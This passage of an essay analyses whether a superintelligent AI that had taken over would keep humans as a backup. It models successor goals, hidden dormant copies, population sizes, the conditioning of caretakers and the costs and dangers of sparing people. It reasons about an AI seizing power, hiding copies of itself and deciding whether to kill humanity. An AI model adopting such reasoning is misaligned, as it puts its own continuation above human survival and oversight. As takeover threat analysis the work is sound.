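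If the survivors have lost the old software, they will have to invent a new AI, and they won't be trying to make one that cares about paperclips. If they succeed, it will do what they want. If they fail, it may have a goal that nobody intended, but there are a great many such goals, and the backup would help the paperclip maker only if the survivors happened to produce the same one.

Survivors might be more likely to rebuild the same AI than it seems, since language models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes. But giving the same wrong answer is very different from having the same final goal. The survivors would also have different data and might use different methods.

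The new AI would probably share some of the old one's intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and preserving itself. But if the old AI's goal was to make paperclips and the new one's was to make staples, this wouldn't help the old AI, because energy used to make staples can't be used to make paperclips. If the old AI still had an inactive copy somewhere, the survivors would have created a competitor for it.

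### Goals that a successor might share

The argument works much better for some goals than for others. As before, *r* is the chance that survivors build another AI and *g* the chance that it has the old AI's goal. Let *V* be the value, by the old AI's standards, of a future run by an AI with that goal, and *v* the value of a future run by an AI with a different one. The expected gain from a restart is then

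*r* × (*g* × *V* + (1 − *g*) × *v*)

For a paperclip maker, *v* is close to zero. If *r* is one half, *g* is 1 in 100 and *V* is 100, the expected gain is 0.5. If the old AI instead wants knowledge to exist, and an AI with a different goal would typically produce half as much knowledge as one with the same goal, then *v* is 50. The expected gain is then about 25, fifty times as much.

An AI that valued knowledge for its own sake would get some of what it wanted from almost any capable successor, because knowledge helps with nearly every goal. Even an AI that only wanted to make staples would study physics to find better ways of making them. An AI that wanted intelligence to exist would gain something even if people never built another machine, because people are intelligent. Vinge's remark is a much better reason for AIs like these to keep people, since people wouldn't have to restore any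 particular AI.

Whether a different successor would be acceptable depends on the details of the original AI's goal. An AI that wanted people or machines to understand the universe might accept many different successors. One that wanted to know as many digits of pi as possible probably would not, because few other AIs would devote a galaxy's resources to calculating them.

Nobody knows how likely a superintelligence is to have a widely shared goal. Writers use paperclips as a simple example, without evidence that an AI would want them. An AI trained on human writing might well come to value knowledge or intelligence. It could do so without caring whether people were happy, and might prefer to fill the world with more efficient minds and keep only a few people in reserve.

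### Switching on a stored copy

An AI with a less popular goal could leave survivors a copy of its software, which would satisfy premise 4 as long as the copy didn't decay and nobody altered it.

A stored copy of the AI would leave people with much less to do. If the copy is in a working computer with a working power supply, somebody only has to press a switch, which a simple machine could probably do too. If the computer no longer works and there are no spares, survivors may have to rebuild the chip industry before they can run the software, and the copy would have to stay readable for however many decades or centuries that takes.

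People would be most useful to the AI if its computer still worked but something around it didn't. They might dig out a blocked entrance, replace a cable or repair a generator. Such work could become difficult after a long collapse. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) warns that even standby generators may be hard to maintain for long without industry.

Survivors might also get electricity from wind. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That is an average of just under 6 kilowatts, but a single server with eight modern AI chips can use 10 or more. Survivors could build more windmills, and a superintelligence might be able to store a small version of itself that needed less power, though it would have to plan for this before the disaster.

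Survivors would also have to find the copy and work out what it was. Blanco and colleagues note that research on communicating with people in the distant future has mostly been about warning them of buried toxic or nuclear waste. The AI would instead want people to dig up what it had buried and turn it on. An honest account of what the AI had done, and what it wanted, might discourage them from doing so.

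The better the survivors were at restoring an AI, the less confident the old AI could be that they would restore it unchanged. People who could only press a switch would have no choice about the AI's goals, but people who could rebuild a computer and repair damaged software might be able to change those goals or use parts of the software in an AI of their own. Encryption could make such changes harder, but it could also make the software harder to repair.

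### Survivors who know their history

Survivors might know what the stored copy was and refuse to switch it on. If the old AI had killed most of humanity and kept a few people alive in case it broke down, those people's descendants would have good reason to destroy every copy they found.

That refusal might be hard to maintain for centuries. Rodriguez thinks survivors of a disaster caused by technology are unlikely to reject technology altogether, because every group would have to agree. Even when nearly every country bans something, people look for substitutes. For example, after a ban on lasers that blind people permanently, developers made lasers that do so temporarily. Rodriguez adds that enforcing a ban everywhere would probably take advanced weapons and surveillance.

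But her argument is about technology in general, and survivors could have electricity, medicine and even computers without running that particular AI. If a copy of it survived, a single reckless group could still restart it against everyone else's wishes. Without a copy, a group that defied the ban would build an AI for its own purposes, which would help the old AI only if the new one happened to share its goal.

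Survivors might also build an AI to protect themselves from the old one. They would have lived under a superintelligence, or heard about it from their grandparents, so they would know to look for hidden copies, and their new AI could help find them. The old AI would then have been better off leaving no survivors and relying on its other backups.

### Whether dependent people would want the AI back

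In A. Nobody's essay, the caretakers would depend on the AI for everything, so they might be more willing to help. The essay predicts that repairing the AI after a disaster would become instinctive.

In the first few days, survivors who were cold and hungry would probably be glad to switch on anything that had looked after them before, without asking much about its long-term plans. Their dependence could therefore help the AI if it needed a quick repair or if a stored copy was nearby.

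Survivors would be much less useful to the AI as a backup if they had to rebuild it from scratch. Anyone who survived the first few years would have found another way to get food and shelter, so they would no longer need the AI to stay alive. Their grandchildren would never have experienced its comforts, and might hear stories that life under it was a golden age or that it was a prison.

In the essay, A. Nobody recognises that the caretakers might not stay loyal. If a disaster cut them off from the AI, some might start thinking independently and realise that it wasn't all-powerful. A. Nobody also admits that too much control could make them useless as caretakers. A commenter asks whether people made completely obedient and content would still be flexible enough to solve problems in an emergency.

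Even loyal caretakers would want the AI back for the comforts it gave them, not for its paperclips, so they might be just as happy with a different AI that looked after them.

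## How many people a backup would need and how they would live

An AI that kept humanity as a backup might keep more than eight billion people living much as they do now, several smaller populations in different places, a single small group under close management, or only frozen embryos and records of human genomes. The choice would depend on what the AI wanted people to do after a disaster, because it takes far fewer people to survive for thousands of years than to make a computer chip.

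### Embryos in a freezer

Embryos would take the fewest resources to keep. Cameron Smith, an anthropologist who studies how many people a starship should carry, says one could carry frozen sperm and eggs with a few human "tenders". But Wall reports in *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* that Smith has avoided the idea because it is so different from how people have always lived.

Frozen embryos alone would make a poor backup for an AI. After a disaster, someone would have to thaw the embryos, carry them to birth and bring up the children, and it would be about twenty years before any of them could repair a power station. If robots survived to do all this, they could presumably restart the AI instead. Embryos would mainly be useful as a supplement to a small group of living people, who could use them to add genetic variety.

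### The smallest population that could last

Most estimates of the smallest population that could last come from research on starships whose crews would live on board for generations. This research is also relevant to Earth. Marin's *The HERITAGE project* describes its simulation as useful for studying any self-sustaining colony, and even endangered species.

In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) used a computer program to simulate a 6,300-year space journey and found that 98 people was the smallest starting crew that reliably lasted to the end. Each year the program worked out who had died, paired men and women at random and decided whether they had a child. It banned pairings between relatives, and in the year 2500 of the journey it simulated a plague-like disaster affecting 30 percent of the crew. Marin and Beluffi ran the simulation 100 times for each starting size.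 About half of the crews that began with 50 people lasted to the end, as did at least 94 percent of those that began with 68 or more.

The result depends on strict birth control. Women could have children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and once the ship was 90 percent full, nobody could conceive until deaths made room. These rules mattered more than crew size. When the program instead limited childbearing to ages 35 to 40 and allowed about two children per woman regardless of conditions on board, even a crew of 14,000 died out after around 1,300 years.

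Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit, partly because they left out genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. To allow for drift, conservation biologists use a rule of thumb called the 50/500 rule, which calls for 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. Some geneticists would double both numbers. Ignoring new mutations, a population with *N* breeding members loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variety in each generation. With 50 members that is 1 percent, so about 2 percent would be left after 400 generations, or roughly 10,000 years. With 500 members, about 67 percent would be left.

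Smith (2014) is much more cautious in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*. He recommends 40,000 people, including 23,400 of reproductive age, for a journey of only about 150 years. He expects at least one severe catastrophe on the way. According to Wall, he also told a NASA working group that wild vertebrate populations rarely fall below 5,000 to 7,000. Those that do may enter an extinction vortex, in which a shortage of mates reduces births, which worsens the shortage.

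Smith and Marin have since co-written *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), which traces their disagreement partly to different aims. Marin was looking for the smallest crew that could work, because every extra kilogram on a spacecraft is expensive, while Smith wanted a wide margin for disasters. The paper treats Smith's highest figures as too high and suggests a total of about 4,000 people, living in villages of 500 to 1,000.

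A superintelligence could probably manage with numbers near the bottom of these ranges, because it could plan every birth, correct harmful mutations and use frozen genetic material. Genetics alone would give it little reason to keep more than a few hundred people.

### The people it takes to make a computer

A few hundred people could not make a modern computer. In 2010 the novelist Charles Stross guessed that maintaining the technology of the time would take between 100 million and one billion people. His upper figure covers North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?*, 2010). To support the lower figure, he guessed that civil aviation alone may need half a million people (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*). Even a speciality with only 500 experts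 would have to train about 20 newcomers a year, and would need people to teach them.

Economic history gives similar numbers. John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, points out that the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy required, and together had fewer than one billion people until 1980. Starting from the United States and adding the people abroad who supply it, he gets about 600 million. One commenter thinks half a million to a million people could probably sustain civilisation with enough automation, but a disaster that stopped the AI might well stop the automation too.

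These are rough guesses for a whole modern economy, including its airlines. A group that only had to make a few simple computers could be smaller. *Minimum number of settlers for survival on another planet* (Salotti, 2019) estimates how much working time settlers would need to produce everything they used, which depends heavily on how many technologies they had to master. A later version of the model puts the minimum for survival on Mars at only 110 people. A colony that also had to make its own AI chips would need many more.

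Even allowing for all this, the gap is enormous. Stross's lower figure is about a million times Marin and Beluffi's.

A small population could close the gap by growing, if the AI could wait. At 1 percent a year, 1,000 people would become 100 million in just under 1,200 years. But for most of history the world's population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year, and at that rate the same growth would take more than 11,000 years. Small groups also tend to lose skills, so the descendants might have to rediscover much of what the original thousand knew.

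An AI that only wanted people for simple repairs, such as replacing a cable, might keep a few hundred. One that wanted chip factories running again within decades would need a large part of an industrial society. Even then, a billion people would probably be enough, so the backup argument gives the AI no reason to keep the other seven billion.

### One population or several

Nobody expects the AI to keep as few people as it can, even though a small group would use less food and energy and be easier to watch and condition. The essay cites East Germany and North Korea as states that used surveillance to make people behave predictably, but acknowledges that hidden discontent can break out when control weakens. These are odd examples for a small group, since both states had populations in the millions.

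An engineer would probably want several groups, because people who live together under one set of rules can catch the same disease, forget the same skill or join the same revolt. Hein and colleagues propose separate villages partly so that one catastrophe is less likely to kill everyone and a sick village can go into quarantine. In a simulation they include, where each village began with 1,000 people, a random catastrophe pushed one village into an extinction vortex, but the rest did not collapse with it.

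The villages could still fail together, as data centres can, if a pandemic reached them all or the AI had made the same mistake in bringing everyone up. Distance wouldn't prevent a shared mistake, so the villages would also need different customs and beliefs. Then if people in one village refused to switch on a stored copy of the AI, people in another might agree to.

The villages would need only a little contact to avoid inbreeding. Another conservation rule of thumb is that about one migrant per generation is enough to stop small populations drifting apart genetically.

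Skills are harder to spread out. If only one village knows how to grind lenses and that village is lost, everyone loses the skill, so each important skill should exist in at least two places. This again raises the number of people needed, and each additional group gives the AI more to watch.

### Life as a caretaker

The caretakers' world has no famine, war or disease, and the work isn't exhausting. The AI teaches people that life without it would be chaos. After a few generations, nobody can imagine living any other way, and people police one another. According to the essay, this kind of upbringing is better than altering people's genes or brains, which might damage the problem-solving ability that made them worth keeping.

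According to A. Nobody, children are the part of the plan that could ruin it. The AI would have to limit births, but people might still want children however much it conditioned them. A. Nobody considers weakening that wish with drugs or genetic changes, moving pregnancy into artificial wombs, and awarding permission to have a child by merit or lottery. People who were refused might resent those who were allowed to have children. In the end, the AI might abolish natural reproduction.

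As evidence, the essay claims that policies such as forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy have consistently provoked discontent, instability or rebellion. Many people hated these policies, but China kept its policy for about 35 years without losing control of the country.

Marin and Beluffi's simulation suggests that the problem gets worse as the population gets smaller. A country of millions can usually let people decide for themselves whether to have children, because their choices average out, but a group of 98 needs rules about who may have a child, when, and with whom. Keeping the smallest possible number of people would require the most control over reproduction, where A. Nobody most expects resistance, even though the small number is supposed to make people easier to control.

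### Obedience and usefulness

The commenter who doubted that completely obedient people could still improvise calls this conflict the autonomy paradox. People may rebel if the AI controls them too little, but too much control may destroy the ability it kept them for.

A. Nobody largely agreed, and replied that crude attempts to engineer happiness might create more problems than they solved. A. Nobody expected that a superintelligence would probably consider something more flexible, including the separate groups with varying amounts of freedom the commenter had suggested. A. Nobody thought this would preserve people more effectively but still reduce them to "fragments of our former agency".

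The conflict hardly matters for simple jobs like replacing a cable, because an obedient person can follow instructions, but a simple robot could do those jobs too. People would be most valuable in emergencies that the AI hadn't foreseen and so couldn't have written instructions for.

The AI might try to keep people resourceful by holding drills in which it withdrew and left them to repair things alone. A realistic drill would probably involve some cold and hunger. It would also teach people that they could live without the AI, the idea their upbringing was meant to suppress.

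Later in the discussion, A. Nobody became more pessimistic, arguing that people are too competitive and fearful for an AI to trust and that it would therefore have to modify them, perhaps until it was hard to call them humanity.

### What would count as preserving humanity

People mean different things by preserving humanity. A few hundred survivors are enough to preserve the biological species, but preserving human culture also requires them to keep some of its languages, arts and memories, and a group raised to know nothing of the past would keep very little. Someone who cares mainly about the people alive today would find either result appalling, since a population of 40,000 would be about one person for every 200,000 alive now.

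Others care most about whether people can still shape their own future. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential for a desirable future. By that definition, an AI that kept a contented group of caretakers forever would have caused an existential catastrophe even though humanity survived.

| What the AI keeps | The species | Human culture | People alive today | Control over the future |
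|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos and genomes | Only if someone revives them | Only in records | None | None |
| One small managed population | Yes | Very little | Almost none | None |
| Several separate populations | Yes, more securely | Some, if the AI allows it | Very few | A little, in the freer groups |
| Humanity much as it is | Yes | Most of it | Most of them | Only while the AI allows it |

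### Whether such survival would be better than extinction

Many people would choose the managed garden over extinction, which is permanent. Its inhabitants might enjoy their lives, and they might outlive the AI. The disaster it had kept them for would also give them a chance to get free. One writer, A. Nobody, would want to live there but doubts that the AI would choose someone without the right technical skills.

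A commenter in *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet* doubts that human values rule out life as an AI's pets, because people evolved without AIs and had no opportunity to evolve an aversion to being kept by them. But the commenter is imagining an AI that cares about human thriving, while an AI that kept people as a backup would care only about whether they could still serve as one.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks even a kind owner would be a disaster. *Why We Shouldn’t Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines* (Meckien, 2024) introduces a talk in which he draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that never happens. A comfortable caretaker would therefore be unfree, and so would everybody else on a planet that the AI had otherwise left alone. Someone could accept this argument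 and still prefer such a life to extinction.

Suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to preventing suffering, could lead to a harsher verdict. Its supporters might have little objection to the garden A. Nobody describes if the people there don't really suffer. But the AI would keep them comfortable only because comfort made them reliable, and it would have no reason to avoid using fear or pain if those worked better. The people in the essay already stay loyal partly because they are terrified of losing the AI.

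A tiny population could contain a great deal of suffering if the AI kept it going long enough. Ten thousand people who each live 80 years need about 125 births a year to keep their number steady. Over a billion years that comes to 125 billion lives, slightly more than the usual estimates of how many people have ever been born. If most of those lives were miserable, someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could reasonably say that extinction would have been better.

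## Whether people would be the best backup, and worth the risk

An AI that could set aside land and energy for a few hundred caretakers, or for a billion people, could use the same land and energy for machines. Premise 5 of the backup argument is that people would still add something beyond what the machines provide. Premise 6 is that this benefit would justify the resources people use and the danger they pose.

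### What else the AI could keep in reserve

The simplest backup for an AI is another copy running somewhere else, which can take over at once if a flood destroys a data centre. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes controlled tests in which the best models' success rate across 11 simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025, but the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds weak evidence that models can replicate on their own in work by Pan and colleagues, and weak evidence that they can't in work by Black and colleagues. Neither team showed a model replicating without help against realistic obstacles, such as having to obtain computers and avoid detection.

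Those obstacles matter to an AI that is hiding from people. A superintelligence that had already taken control would own the computers, so making copies would be routine.

Running copies protect against local disasters, but they share faults and receive the same updates. A dormant machine, unplugged in a sealed metal box, avoids some of this because neither an electromagnetic pulse nor a faulty update can reach it. The AI could fit it with a mechanical timer that a robot winds back every year, so that the machine would start by itself if the robots stopped coming. It could also set some machines' timers for a year and others' for a century, so that they wouldn't all start while a danger lingered. Some parts would then have to last a century, which no computer has yet had to do.

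A base on the Moon could survive an asteroid impact or a war that ruined the Earth, and bases around other stars would be safer still. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's likely future alongside superintelligent AI, puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion. An AI that had started to spread through them could lose everything on Earth and send a copy back to rebuild, and it would hardly need people to do so. The backup argument therefore matters most before the AI has working bases far from Earth, a period that might be short.

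Distance doesn't protect copies from a fault that was already in their software when they left. To guard against such a fault, the AI would want backups that think differently. It could design AIs on different principles and run them on different hardware. It could also keep some of the models that human companies built before it took over, since these wouldn't contain any mistake it had introduced into its own designs.

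The closest substitute for people would be biological machines built for the task. Nobody can make one today, but Cotra has suggested that advanced AI might design tiny, partly biological machines. A larger version might be an animal that could hibernate until something woke it, with good hands and enough intelligence to repair a generator. Its nerves would be as safe from an electromagnetic pulse as a person's are. The AI would have to make sure the animal shared its goals, which people have found hard to do with the minds they build. But it would have the same problem with people, whom it couldn't design from scratch.

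The table shows roughly which failures each backup would cover on its own.

| Backup | Solar storm or pulse | Destruction of the Earth's surface | Fault in the AI's software | Attack by a rival AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies in many places | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Dormant shielded machines | Yes | Only if very deep | Only if the stored version lacks the fault | If the rival can't find them |
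| Sites away from Earth | If shielded | Yes | No | If far away or hidden |
| AIs of varied design | If shielded | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Biological machines | Yes | No | Yes, if they don't run the software | Poorly |
| People | Yes | No | Yes | Poorly |

People do well in two columns, but so do biological machines, and the AI could combine the other backups. For example, it might bury several AIs of different designs on the Moon, switched off and shielded, with robots to bring them back to Earth. To be worth keeping as a backup, people would have to add something to the whole collection, which is much harder than outperforming any one backup in it.

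### Whether that leaves anything for people to do

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general claim that AI will need people. They argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that happy, healthy, free people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. They say people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant. They also cite chess and medicine, where doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less well than the AI does alone.

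Of their replies, only the one to the argument from diversity bears on premise 5. Even if a superintelligence would benefit from other points of view, it could design a wide range of AI minds to provide them. These could differ from one another far more than people do, since people all have brains of roughly the same design and most have been to school. The AI minds would also take much less energy to run.

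This reply is strongest when the AI wants advice. A council of varied AIs is no use if a disaster has stopped the computers they run on, and the evidence from diagnosis is about what happens when the AI is working. The supplement also sets slightly too high a standard for a backup when it says that people would have to be the *best* way for the AI to get something it wanted. People could be worse than every machine on the list and still be worth keeping if they sometimes succeeded when all the machines failed, just as someone with a very good lock may still buy a mediocre alarm because it might work when the lock doesn't.

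An optimiser would then consider whether another use of the same resources would succeed more often. With the resources needed to feed a town, it could probably dig another vault. Keeping people would be worthwhile only if they protected it better than the extra vault would, and there are a few reasons to think they might.

One reason to keep people is that they already exist. The AI would have to design and test a biological machine, whereas people already have hands, an immune system and the ability to make more people. This saves the AI work only once, and the saving matters less as the AI gains resources. It matters most at the start. On the day the AI takes over, it may have no lunar base or varied AIs, and people may be the only backup of a different design. An AI that killed everyone before it had tested its vaults would be making a smaller version of the gamble that Heninger describes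 for AI Impacts. Once it had tested the vaults, it would no longer have this reason to wait.

People have also built AI once, while no vault has ever rebuilt anything. But that is one success from one attempt, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. Any AI that looks into its own origins will find that somebody built it, whether civilisations like ours nearly always build AI or hardly ever do, so it can't learn much from this about how often such civilisations succeed.

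The AI could also improve its vaults' record fairly quickly by running drills. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). After one success in one attempt, that is two thirds. If the AI shut down part of its network 1,000 times and the vault restarted it every time, the estimate would be 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 percent. However, these drills would only test the vault against disasters the AI had thought of.

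The best reason to keep people is that they may survive dangers nobody foresaw. The AI designed every vault, robot and biological machine on the list. If it misunderstood some part of physics or overlooked a danger, all of them might share the mistake, including the ones it had tried to make different. People evolved independently of the AI. They have survived ice ages and epidemics without anyone planning for it, and they live in deserts, on mountains and in the Arctic.

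This is a good argument for keeping *something* that the AI didn't design, but the old models from human companies would partly meet that need, and so would other animals if the AI bred them for intelligence. The argument also covers only dangers to the AI's designs. Past survival is little evidence that people would survive new dangers, such as a weapon that one superintelligence built to use against another. An AI that kept its caretakers in a managed garden would have designed the garden, so the AI's blind spots could kill them too. The argument best supports keeping a large, scattered and independent population, which an AI would find hardest to control.

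*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* rejects premise 5, arguing that a superintelligence with mature technology would have no instrumental use for humanity at all. That seems too strong to claim with certainty, since nobody can list the dangers that a mature AI would still have failed to foresee. But it may well be close to the truth, and at this stage the backup argument can rely only on humanity having some small remaining use.

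### Keeping people in case they turn out to be useful

An AI that saw no use for people might still hesitate to kill them, because if it later found that it needed them, it might be unable to undo the mistake. Sparing them would leave it free to change its mind. The value of putting off an irreversible step while one may still learn something relevant is called option value, and Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues appeal to it in their open letter.

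Keeping people in case they are needed later could take few resources, as an invented example shows. Suppose the AI sees a 1 in a million chance that it will discover a need for people in the next century, and that the discovery would be worth a millionth of everything it could ever achieve. Keeping the option open for that century is then worth a trillionth of everything it could achieve. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a century is a ten-millionth of a billion years, so by that measure the resources needed to keep people for the century would be about 20,000 times smaller than the value of the option.

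But keeping people alive would take resources, and the AI might need only records, which it could study later to work out whether people had been useful for anything. One suggestion in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is that a very stingy superintelligence could let humanity die and restart it when convenient. It would use genetic data, internet archives to restore the culture, and a temporary society of AIs that pretended to be human. If that worked, extinction would be reversible from the AI's point of view, though everyone alive today would still be dead.

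*AI Needs Us?* argues that no record could be good enough. An AI might have a decent model of the world economy and still miss a small human invention or cultural shift that made the model wrong, and statistical summaries tend to leave out the rare events that matter. The essay concludes that a superintelligence that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep people alive to continue observing them. The argument has some force for an AI with that goal, but one that wanted to make paperclips would have little reason to care about human cultural shifts, especially since there would be none to predict if it killed everyone.

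Reviving people from records takes working machines, and the emergency in question is one in which the machines have stopped. So records will probably do if the AI thinks it may someday want people as workers or research subjects, but if it thinks it may someday want them as a backup, it has to keep some alive. It wouldn't need to keep all eight billion, because it could find out whether people would make a good backup by experimenting on a small group until it had an answer, which might take a few generations.

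Option value also doesn't account for the danger of keeping people alive. In the invented example, a 1 in a trillion chance of people ruining everything during the century would cancel the benefit of waiting. Soares also mentions in *But why would the AI kill us?* that distant galaxies are slipping out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that slowed down to keep its options open on Earth would permanently lose the chance to reach some of those galaxies.

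### What people would cost

People need sunlight, and an AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth alive in the ordinary way would mean leaving a gap in the sphere for sunlight.

The size of the gap follows from two measurements. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and orbits at a distance *D* of about 150 billion metres. Sunlight spreads out over a sphere of area 4π*D*², and the Earth intercepts a disc of area π*R*². Its share is therefore

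π*R*² / 4π*D*² = (*R* / 2*D*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to the view that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Yudkowsky argues that they won't spare the Earth just because they would give up little by doing so, since they would also have to want to. He compares this to asking the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone wouldn't make him send it. Even if he spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could pay for fewer than three billion things, and there are far more than that to choose from.

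The backup argument differs slightly from the claim he is attacking, because it gives the AI a reason to spare humanity. But he adds that a reason may not be enough. Arnault might value a biscuit at more than $77, but he still wouldn't pay that much if he could get one cheaper somewhere else. Premise 5 applies here too, since an AI that could get the same protection from a vault in a mine would have no reason to get it by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere.

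Yudkowsky thinks that a system trained to solve very hard problems will tend to be tenacious about everything, so it would probably care about even half a billionth of the sunlight it could collect. His example is the chess program Stockfish, which defends nearly every pawn even though it has no feelings about them. A version that let its opponent take one now and then would be more complicated to build. Chess has a single clear goal, so the analogy doesn't prove that a superintelligent AI would behave the same way. But an AI that ignored such small gains wouldn't help the backup argument much. It might leave people alone, but it wouldn't go to any trouble to keep them for a tiny improvement in its chances. An AI that did go to that trouble would also care about the sunlight it lost by keeping them.

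The sunlight figure is too high in one way. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, as Yudkowsky notes. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Crops waste most of the light that falls on a field, but an AI might make food more efficiently, and a hundred caretakers would need very little.

In other ways, it is much too low. It leaves out the Earth itself, which contains about half of the mass of the four rocky planets and around 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets. If an AI wanted to turn planets into machinery, the share of planetary mass it would give up by leaving the Earth whole would be millions of times larger than the share of sunlight it would give up by leaving the gap in its collectors. It could recover most of that mass by moving people into a small artificial habitat, but this would be another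 planned environment with the AI's blind spots built in.

The figure also leaves out the delay from building factories slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano makes guesses close to Greenblatt's, at around a month and a billionth of the AI's resources or less. But he thinks the calculation changes if several AIs are competing. One AI might lose a large part of its share by delaying a couple of days, even though AIs as a group would lose almost nothing. An AI in a race might therefore have to give up a backup that would be well worth the delay once the race was over.

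### People as a threat

The more serious objection to keeping people as a backup is that they are dangerous. Soares argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped them, and the second could be a match for the first even if people alone were not. The ability to build a superintelligence, which is people's main qualification as a backup, would therefore also be a reason to kill them. The first AI could instead build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever people came up with next, and monitor them closely enough to catch every attempt despite their efforts to evade it, but Soares thinks killing them would be easier.

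The usual reply is that a small, watched population couldn't build another AI. Making modern chips takes a large part of an industrial economy, and a few hundred caretakers watched by an AI would have no chance of setting that up in secret. Guarding them would also be easy. One commenter on Soares's post estimates that several superintelligent guards for every person would need few resources compared with feeding the person, and could also run the heating and the hospital. Christiano guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from people well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

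The reply is convincing against Soares's claim that killing people is easier than sparing them, at least if the AI is firmly in charge. It is less convincing during a takeover. Christiano thinks a weaker AI might find it hard to be sure that people weren't a threat without killing them. Such an AI would have to keep its human backup alive when people were most dangerous to it, although it could hide a small group and kill the rest.

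People kept too weak to build a rival AI might still be able to rebuild the original later, because the AI only needs them to be harmless while it is running. A group of 1,000 people is no threat to it. If a disaster stopped the AI, its guards would stop working too, and the same group could, in principle, grow into an industrial society over a thousand years or more.

This makes the idea workable for an AI that can wait, but it moves the danger to a worse moment. Once the guards are gone, nobody is left to stop people from building an AI of their own. This does the old AI no further harm if it is gone for good, but if it has a dormant copy set to wake on a timer, people might build theirs before the timer runs out, and the copy could wake to find a rival in charge.

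A. Nobody's ruthless optimiser accepts no risk from people, but by that standard it would have to rule out every other backup too. A vault might start up by accident and produce a second AI that didn't trust the first, and an AI of a different design might turn out to have different goals. If the optimiser accepts small risks from these backups, it would have to weigh the danger of keeping people against the benefit in the same way.

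### Putting numbers on the bargain

The comparison can be written as

net gain = *V* × *f* × *s* × *r* × *g* × *m* − *c* − *d*

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and

- *V* is the value, to the AI, of everything it could still achieve;
- *f* is the chance that the AI fails despite its precautions;
- *s*, *r* and *g* are, as before, the chances that people survive, that they build another AI and that it has the old goals;
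- *m* is the share of these cases that no other backup would have covered;
- *c* is the cost of keeping people;
- *d* is the expected loss from the danger they pose.

Set *V* to 1, so that every other quantity is a fraction of the AI's whole future. For illustration, let *f* be 0.001, *s* 0.3, *r* 0.1, *g* 0.01 and *m* 0.1. Nobody has measured any of these, and a different guess for each would be easy to defend. The benefit is then

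0.001 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or 3 parts in 100 million.

The fraction of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, can serve as *c*. It is the only input that comes from a measurement, and using it here treats the Sun's output as all of the AI's resources. The benefit of keeping people is about 67 times as large, so on these numbers it easily outweighs the lost sunlight. It might not outweigh the loss of the Earth's matter. If going without that matter deprived the AI of even a ten-millionth of its future, that loss alone would exceed the benefit.

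The danger is more likely to outweigh the benefit. If people cause a total loss, the AI loses *V*, which is 1, so *d* is the chance that they do. A chance of 3 in 100 million cancels the whole benefit. The next table repeats the calculation with different guesses.

| Illustrative case | Benefit | After the sunlight cost | Chance of total loss that leaves no net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | About 3 × 10⁻⁸ | About 3 in 100 million |
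| *g* raised to 0.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1.5 in a million |
| *m* lowered to 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Already a net loss |
| *m* lowered to 0 | 0 | −4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Already a net loss |

Raising *g* to one half makes people fifty times as valuable. An AI might raise it that far with an intact stored copy or a widely shared goal.

The third case shows how quickly other backups reduce the benefit of keeping people. If the AI had three other backups, and each missed a tenth of disasters independently of the others, all three would miss only one disaster in a thousand. People would then no longer be worth the sunlight they use. Real backups share some weaknesses, so the share of disasters that all three miss would probably be between 0.001 and 0.1. If the other backups cover everything that people would, *m* is 0 and so is the benefit. Keeping people would then only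 use resources and add risk, however much the AI had at stake.

For an AI that can reach billions of galaxies, one planet and the sunlight falling on it are far too small a share of its future to matter. But a larger *V* increases the danger of keeping people alive along with the benefit, so it affects the AI's choice less than one might expect.

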